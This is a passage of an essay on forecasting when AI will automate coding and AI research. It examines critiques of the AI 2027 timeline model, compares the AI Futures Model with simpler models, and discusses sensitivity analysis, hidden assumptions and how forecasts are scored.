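| The average growth since 2019 continues (METR's trend) | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off when recent methods run out | never | never |

titotal endorses none of them. The top two dates in the middle column have passed without a superhuman coder, but that rules out only the most extreme curves. The others differ in whether growth keeps accelerating, stays steady or stops, and eleven data points can't settle that.

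He sides with METR's researchers, who chose a plain exponential because they had so few data points. A simpler curve is less likely to follow noise. But it still assumes that the next sixteen doublings will be exactly as hard as the last nine. Even METR's two exponentials, one fitted to the whole period and one to the recent past, give dates several years apart.

The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have fit on their own blog. But titotal concludes that people shouldn't base decisions on such a model, while the AI Futures Project thinks forecasters should give each curve a weight and argue about the weights.

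### Can a flawed model still guide a decision?

The project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding problems. Correcting all the problems they raised, and a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the exchange as the way models become less wrong.

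titotal's standard comes from physics, where a model needs a strong theoretical reason or a good record on existing data before anyone acts on it. He thinks this one had neither, and he saw people making major life decisions because of it. He recommends plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty.

The model's makers reply that nobody can avoid the question. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, pays a large cost now for benefits over a whole career, and enrolling without thinking about AI amounts to assuming that it won't change the profession soon. "Extreme uncertainty" doesn't settle the choice, because it could mean an equal chance in each of the next thousand years or giving some weight to AI company staff who expect very capable AI within a few years. The model's makers would combine judgement with a published model, which other people can correct, and they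 still considered theirs one of the best available.

Both sides are partly right because, as with estimates of risk, some decisions need only a bound on the probability. If a precaution is worthwhile whenever the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 is above 10 percent, the model's errors didn't affect that decision, since the corrected figure was 30 percent. Lifland thought the chance would stay above 10 percent even without the accelerating curve. But if a decision made sense only above 40 percent, such as spending one's retirement savings, the errors would have led someone to make it wrongly.

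Publishing a rough model because it is the best available is reasonable only if readers can see how rough it is. The forecast had no notice that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" until the authors added one in December 2025. They had assumed this was obvious, and it probably was to other forecasters, but the scenario reached a far larger audience.

### A new model and later dates

At the end of December 2025 the project released a replacement, the AI Futures Model, which it has since revised. Its main milestone is an automated coder, a system that could replace all of a company's human programmers without having to be 30 times faster and more numerous. To compare the two models on the same milestone, the project also used the new one to calculate when a superhuman coder would arrive. With every parameter at its median, the date moved from January 2027, which the old model's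 accelerating curve gave, to December 2031. The new date is a little over three years later than the one from the old model's steady curve.

| Reason for the five-year delay | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mainly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| Computing power and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
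| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

The largest change came partly from the programming error and partly from a structural assumption that the modelers hadn't noticed they were making. In the old model, if AI made researchers twice as productive, software improved twice as fast for as long as that lasted. But researchers find the easy improvements first. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave an extreme case in which an AI system that could speed up today's research a million times would achieve very little because algorithms were already close to their limits.

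Only about seven months of the five-year delay came from AI systems improving more slowly than the old model had predicted. The rest came from people rethinking how AI research works, which they could have done in April 2025 without waiting for new data.

The new date is still well inside Lifland's original 80 percent range of 2025 to 2039. His overall estimate of 2030, which allowed for mistakes he couldn't identify, was closer to the new model's date than either old model's date was.

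Lifland now gives accelerating growth a 90 percent weight, up from 45, and α varies from run to run. Kokotajlo uses the same model with his own parameters, and it predicts an automated coder in 2029. When he replaces the accelerating trend with a steady exponential and changes nothing else, the date becomes 2034.

### Thirty-three parameters or eight

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Its model has 8 parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33. Kwa admired the larger model's detail but objected that changing one parameter, which controls whether doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate that parameter well, so he left the time horizon out of his model.

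His model tracks the share f of AI research work that AI can do. People do the rest, so as f rises, the same number of people concentrate on fewer tasks. The main equation extends the one for ideas in the growth models, with L for human labour, C for computing power and S for the efficiency of software:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^a × C^z / S^b

The exponents a and z correspond to λ there, and b corresponds to φ, which makes new ideas harder to find. The share f then rises along a logistic curve as effective compute, C × S, increases.

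We can roughly check the result by hand. Suppose AI could do 37.5 percent of the work in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's range, and that effective compute must grow 17-fold to raise the share from 50 to 73 percent. On a logistic curve, getting from 37.5 to 99 percent takes about five steps of that size, or roughly a two-million-fold increase. Kwa has software improving 5-fold a year and computing power growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year:

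log(2,000,000) / log(13) = about 5.7 years

That gives the second half of 2031. The full simulation, in which automation speeds up research and the growth of computing power later slows down, has a median in 2032.

Kwa made three assumptions that tend to delay the date. The time horizon does not follow an accelerating trend, AI never takes over quite all of the work, and the tasks left to people limit progress, as in Amdahl's law. So even someone who rejects the accelerating curve altogether can use the model to forecast 99 percent automation in the early 2030s, if computing power and algorithms keep improving at about the present rate.

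The simpler model is no less uncertain, however. Kwa removed the most troublesome parameter by fixing its effect in advance. He replaced it with the 17-fold step, for which he gives a range of about 4.5-fold to 67-fold. Repeating the hand calculation with those values gives dates from 2029 to 2034. That is much narrower than 2028 to 2049, mostly because he chose a narrower range for an input that nobody has measured well. He describes his values as educated guesses, taken partly from other timeline models, and says he built and wrote up the model in about 15 hours.

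For the same reason, the rough agreement between the two models is only weak support for either. Both assume that effective compute keeps growing quickly and that automation follows from it, and Kwa borrowed much of the small model's structure from the large one. He takes the agreement as a sign that the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. He also writes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. The last of titotal's six curves is such a wall, and neither model can show how likely one is.

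Extra detail helped when it corrected an assumption that modellers had good reason to think was wrong. Diminishing returns to research are well documented, and including them changed the forecast more than a year of new data did. Detail can also extend a forecast to a later period. The larger model estimates how AI improves after coding is automated, which Kwa's model doesn't cover. But when a parameter rests on intuition and changing it moves the date by 21 years, it is better to report a separate forecast for each value than to combine them into a single median.

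Better measurements would help more than another model, but they are getting harder to make. When Filan spoke to Lifland, the longest horizon METR had measured, for 50 percent success, was about 14 hours, and the tasks were becoming too easy for the best systems. Writing longer tasks and timing people on them is expensive. Kwa would prefer to measure directly how much AI speeds up research, by comparing developers who use it with developers who don't. According to Filan, who worked at METR at the time, that had become difficult too, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

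## Which checks find hidden assumptions?

The mistakes in the *AI 2027* timeline model remained after many people had read the scenario. *AI 2027* said that "hundreds" of people had reviewed the text, although titotal points out that some of them saw only parts of it. Most reviewers check what is written, and the text usually doesn't state hidden assumptions. The typed-in dates came to light only when an outsider compared the code with the write-up.

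Several other checks look for hidden assumptions more directly. They are easiest to compare on a model small enough to work through by hand.

### A formula with three inputs

In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published what they consider the best simple model for predicting an automated coder. For much the same reasons as Kwa, they no longer wanted to rely mainly on the time horizon. The new formula uses the coding speed-up, meaning how many times faster an AI company's programmers work because they have AI. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so the formula tracks the speed-up minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals:

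months left = D × log₂((E − 1) / (S − 1))

S is today's speed-up, E is the speed-up that corresponds to an automated coder, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2, 20 and 5:

5 × log₂(19 / 1) = about 21 months

That gives May 2028. The trend has to continue for just over four doublings, an improvement on the ten to sixteen in the 2025 forecast.

The evidence for the inputs is thin. Kokotajlo had two sources for today's speed-up, and he chose a value of 2. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April survey of Anthropic's staff, the answers averaged 4.

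The doubling time also comes from staff surveys. Between two surveys seven months apart, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4. Subtracting 1 from each gives a twelvefold rise, from 0.25 to 3, or a doubling every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the model staff used in the second survey was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. He then raised it to 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. According to a footnote from the AI Futures Project, the first figure was the median among staff chosen for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second was a geometric mean. Some of the twelvefold rise could come from that change of method.

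### One input at a time, or all together

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input and leaves the others alone. It costs a few minutes here.

| Input changed | New value | Source of the value | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Speed-up today | 1.04 | METR study, low end | 44 |
| Speed-up today | 1.2 | METR study, high end | 33 |
| Speed-up today | 4 | Anthropic staff survey | 13 |
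| Doubling time | 2 months | Staff surveys, uncorrected | 8.5 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | Staff surveys, corrected | 15 |
| Speed-up needed | 32 | The full AI Futures Model | 25 |

The speed-up needed hardly matters, although it sounds like the most arbitrary of the three. Today's speed-up matters a great deal, even though people could in principle measure it.

But some rows of the table combine beliefs that don't go together. Anyone who trusts the staff survey enough to start from 4 should also use the staff surveys' doubling time of 5 to 9 months instead of 13. Anyone who starts from 1.04 has rejected those surveys and no longer has evidence for a doubling time of 5 months. If they guessed 10 months, they would get more than seven years.

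Changing a model's inputs one at a time can't show how they interact, and it misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) explain why with geometry in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*. If the possible values of three inputs form a cube, with the modeller's best guesses at the centre, moving one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. Every point tested therefore lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, which fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the matching ball fills only a quarter of one percent of the space, and everything outside it goes untested. They reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42 percent failed to explore the combinations properly.

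In *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, a manifesto on how governments should use models, Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) recommend varying everything uncertain at once, including the equations. When three of them did this for forecasts of how much farmland people will irrigate, the estimates varied more than fivefold. They contrast this with a forecast of 510,000 British deaths from Covid-19 if the government did nothing. The modellers gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000, but they varied only one parameter to get it.

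Varying all the inputs takes little computer time. Most of the effort goes into choosing a range for each input and deciding which inputs tend to move together. A careless choice produces a new error, as it did when Bates drew his six answers from different people.

Putting in extreme values takes even less work. If today's speed-up is 1.01, the formula gives 54 months, and if it is 1.001, it gives 71. No study could measure the difference between those speed-ups, so for anyone who thinks AI barely helps programmers, the date depends on a number that nobody can measure. If AI slows programmers down, the formula gives no date. The Reddit user who tried a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds used this kind of test. It quickly shows where a formula stops making sense, but as the AI Futures Project replied at the time, an extreme value for one input can be unfair if the other inputs should have changed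 with it.

### Running it backwards and fitting a rival

We can also run the formula backwards from a speed-up of 2 in mid-August 2026. It gives 1.23 for late September 2025, very close to the first survey's 1.25, but about 1.55 for early April 2026, where the second survey found 4. The formula misses the second survey because Kokotajlo deliberately discounted that survey, and he may well have been right to. But someone who saw only the first comparison would have had no good reason to be impressed by the formula's accuracy.

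Thompson and Smith (2019) rightly argue in *Escape from model-land* that a backcast's agreement with data the modeller already had is weak evidence that a model is good enough, while a clear failure can be strong evidence that it isn't. A backcast would have exposed the programming error in the 2025 model before publication.

Fitting a rival curve tests the functional form. To choose a sensible rival, it helps to know what the formula implies about the work itself. By Amdahl's rule, if AI does a share f of the coding:

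speed-up = 1/(1 − f), so speed-up − 1 = f/(1 − f)

The right-hand side is the share AI does divided by the share people do. If that ratio keeps doubling at regular intervals, f follows a logistic curve that levels off at 100 percent. So the formula's exponential assumes that no part of the job is permanently out of AI's reach, with AI's share rising from half of all coding in August 2026 to 95 percent at a speed-up of 20. Kwa's model has the same curve for research work, so any agreement between the two is less informative.

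Now suppose the curve levels off at 90 percent, because some coding always needs a person. Or suppose it is still rising when it reaches 100 percent, as though heading for 110, so that AI can do all the coding by a definite date. The full AI Futures Model makes the second kind of assumption, on the grounds that it is unrealistic to expect people always to be better at some important coding tasks. The two rival curves below start in August 2026 with the same speed-up and growth rate as the formula.

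| Date | Heading for 90% | Heading for 100% (the formula) | Heading for 110% |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| August 2026 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| January 2027 | 2.9 | 3 | 3.1 |
| June 2027 | 4.4 | 5 | 5.7 |
| November 2027 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Speed-up reaches 20 | never | May 2028 | December 2027 |

Existing data can't distinguish these curves, and the next few months of data won't either. Lifland and colleagues are right that acceleration matters much less here than it did for the time horizon, since it brings the date forward by only about five months. A ceiling matters far more, because a speed-up capped at 10 can't reach 20. Adjusting the three inputs would not have revealed this. But this check covers only the alternatives someone thinks of.

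The same algebra gives a reason to doubt that a speed-up of 20 is the right threshold for an automated coder. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lose its programmers than its AI. By Amdahl's rule, people still do 5 percent of the coding at a speed-up of 20. If that 5 percent is essential and AI can't do it, a company that lost its programmers couldn't ship anything, however fast AI did the rest. A speed-up of 20 is therefore good evidence of an automated coder only if the remaining tasks are about to be automated too.

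### Assumptions that nobody listed as inputs

Even a thorough sensitivity analysis tests only what the modeller thought to vary. Saltelli and others developed sensitivity auditing to address this. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) describes seven rules for the auditor to work through. These include looking for unstated assumptions, checking whether anyone has understated or exaggerated the uncertainty, and asking whether the model addresses the right question.

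One of their examples is PISA, the international test that ranks countries by the skills of their 15-year-olds. The organisers publish a margin of error for each country's score. An audit finds sources of error that this margin leaves out, such as the exclusion of recent immigrants or pupils with special needs, which in some countries removed more than 5 percent of those who should have taken part. It also finds the assumption that one standard suits every country's curriculum. A fuller account might have to give a country's rank as somewhere between fifth and twentieth.

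An audit takes time and depends on the auditor's judgement. People can also misuse it, since opponents of a regulator's assessment can exaggerate the uncertainty as easily as supporters can play it down. The worked examples show that auditing finds omissions, but not that audited models forecast better.

The August update gives a good example of a hidden assumption found through discussion. The AI Futures Project's documents had implied that its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. When the team discussed this, they found that they hadn't thought much about it and that some of them had been assuming no such slowdown. People had therefore been comparing forecasts that answered different questions. All of the forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible.

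Two more problems turned up in the full model. It had treated the current pace of progress as what people would have achieved without AI. That was harmless when AI contributed little to research, but it had started to make the forecasts too early. The model had also let AI companies benefit from better algorithms without spending time training new systems, which made the later stages too fast. Adapting the model to study policies for slowing AI down revealed this second problem. Using a model for a new purpose can be a good check, because people have to look at parts they could ignore before.

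The opposite check is to simplify a model and see whether its result changes. If three inputs give nearly the same date as the full AI Futures Model, most of the detail isn't affecting that date, and critics can focus on those three inputs. The 2020 manifesto describes an extreme case. The US Department of Energy used a model with 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters to assess Yucca Mountain, Nevada, as a site for nuclear waste. But the time water takes to seep down to the waste, a crucial input, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand, so the rest of the detail hardly mattered. In an interview with his university, UOC (2020), Saltelli complained that some models grow so large and slow that nobody can study their properties.

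A small model does not help find an assumption that it shares with the large one. When simplifying, the modeller may also remove what made the problem difficult, as Kwa did by fixing the shape of the time horizon trend in advance.

Comparing the code with the write-up finds a different kind of mistake, but it takes someone with the skill and several days to spare. Payment can help, and it can be cheap. The two $500 rewards for criticism of the 2025 model led to corrections that moved Lifland's median by more than two years. That is only one case, though, and such rewards suit errors that a critic can prove, such as a wrong formula. It is harder to set a price for criticism of a debatable structural assumption. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) offered a better solution to that problem, thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios, because anyone who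 writes one has to decide what should happen instead.

Outside reviewers also need to be asked explicitly to question the model's structure. Bates found that Carlsmith's reviewers mostly put their own numbers into his six steps, as most people will when given a table with blanks for numbers.

### Did three methods agree independently?

The August update used three methods to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, based on the time horizon, the coding speed-up and the revenue of the leading AI company. Each author's three dates were close together. Kokotajlo was struck that they agreed "independently", and took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The authors jointly call the agreement "somewhat encouraging".

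The methods use different data, but each one estimates only how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The same AI Futures Model then converts that estimate into a date, using the same projections of computing power and research staff. Suppose a shared error shifts all three dates by three years, and each method's own errors shift its date by up to six months either way. The three dates will fall within a year of each other, but each will be wrong by at least two and a half years. This is again the objection to Levins's argument from robustness.

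The same people also chose the inputs. The revenue method requires guesses about how much an AI company will earn when it first has an automated coder and how fast revenue will grow. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters used five- to sevenfold because they expected a slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo had cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date about six months closer if growth is steady. All of these choices are defensible, but there are enough of them for an honest forecaster to end up near a familiar date without meaning to.

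The standard protection is to choose the inputs before seeing what they imply, which takes almost no effort. Lifland and his coauthors say they did their best, but admit they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", and that Lifland had looked at the simple formula's results before he set his inputs for the speed-up method. They deserve credit for publishing this. Even without looking, people who have worked on timeline models for more than a year can guess which way each input moves the date. A stronger test would be to give each method to a different person who doesn't know what the others found.

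Within three months, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from these figures that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a figure that high by November at less than 4 percent. All the authors now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers, a later milestone than an automated coder, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They list possible reasons why their model was wrong but have not settled on one.

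This doesn't prove that the August forecast was bad. METR would not have been surprised by a pace of only 1.3 times the historical rate, which would put AI's contribution at about 1.2, and events with a 4 percent chance do happen. But because the three methods agreed, comparing them had given no warning. The November update compares several more simple models, which mostly put the new milestone between early 2027 and mid-2028. Many of them start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's reports about itself, so the same caution applies to their agreement.

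### What a score can confirm

Forecasters can avoid many of these arguments by writing down dated predictions and waiting. *AI 2027* includes many numbers partly for this purpose. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) converts each result into a pace relative to the scenario. If a quantity took 16 months to reach a level that the scenario had it reaching in 12, the pace would be 75 percent.

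The February 2026 estimate put the overall pace at about 65 percent, averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over the individual predictions gave 75 percent, and their median was 84 percent, but nearly half of these predictions were about computing power. The August update used later data, a different set of predictions and several ways of combining them, and put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent, in early 2028.

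Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that readers treat it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he expected reality to be slower. A score below 100 percent is therefore not a failure by the authors' own standards.

The grade is good evidence that the authors were right to expect rapid growth in computing power, revenue and test scores. It provides very little evidence about the scenario's best-known claim, that AI takes over its own development during 2027 and progress becomes far faster. Projecting a single pace forward assumes that this acceleration will happen, but on a longer schedule. The measure most closely tied to the acceleration, how much AI speeds up AI research, was much further behind schedule than the others, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting value.

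Their largest forecasting error was on public concern about AI, which barely changed in the survey they had chosen. They wondered whether they should have picked another measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year before. They may be right, but people who work on AI are badly placed to judge how prominent it is to the public, and forecasters choose a measure in advance so that they can't later overrule it with their impressions.

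Epoch AI scored a much larger group of 421 people, most with some experience in AI. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, they had predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
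| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were mostly good, but the forecasts of effects on the world were worse, with some too high and others too low. The revenue question also started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from several months earlier. Correcting it to about $6.4 billion would still have left the forecast too low. Many people expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the corrected figure, and it grew almost fivefold.

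In the survey's most useful result, people who expected AI to outperform workers at every task by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. So a year of test scores, however well predicted, gave almost no reason to prefer one group's view of the future. Some people with long timelines expect test scores to rise just as fast but think they mean less. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree largely about how much the scores mean.

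In *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. This would stop them from scoring questions that both sides expect to answer correctly. It takes patience, and the two sides may find that they predict the same observations for the next few years. For the August formula, a good question would be whether the speed-up exceeds 10 in a controlled trial, since a ceiling at 90 percent rules that out. A staff survey wouldn't settle it, but controlled trials have become hard to run.

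Scoring forecasts can also reveal a shared bias. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Nearly everyone underestimated progress, superforecasters most of all, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume a slowdown without explaining it. But a single burst of progress can make hundreds of predictions wrong at once, so Todd's results are closer to one observation than to hundreds of separate tests.

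### Leaving room for mistakes nobody has found

Thompson and Smith explain why scoring forecasts isn't enough. Some forecasting is "weather-like": forecasters make a new prediction every few hours and see the result soon afterwards, so they learn how far to trust their model. Other forecasting is "climate-like", because the event is far in the future or happens only once. Forecasting quarterly revenue is fairly weather-like, but forecasting the arrival of an automated coder is climate-like, since it will happen once and the forecasting model will probably have changed several times by then.

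For the second kind, they recommend that experts state how likely it is that the real answer lies outside everything the model can produce. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2013. Its climate models gave a range that contained 90 percent of their results for global temperature in 2100. The panel's experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling in that range, which moved roughly a quarter of the probability outside it. Experts can make this adjustment without further computation and without knowing which assumption is wrong.

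Lifland makes a similar allowance, but he has mostly used it to move his forecasts later. In August 2026 he thought the allowance in his 2025 forecast had been right, and for the same reason he moved his new forecast later, to a median of January 2030 for an automated coder. By November he thought an even more advanced system would probably arrive in 2027. His August range had left some room for this, with a 10 percent chance of an automated coder by June 2027. But an unknown mistake can make a forecast too early or too late, so it is safer to widen the range at both ends, as the climate panel does.
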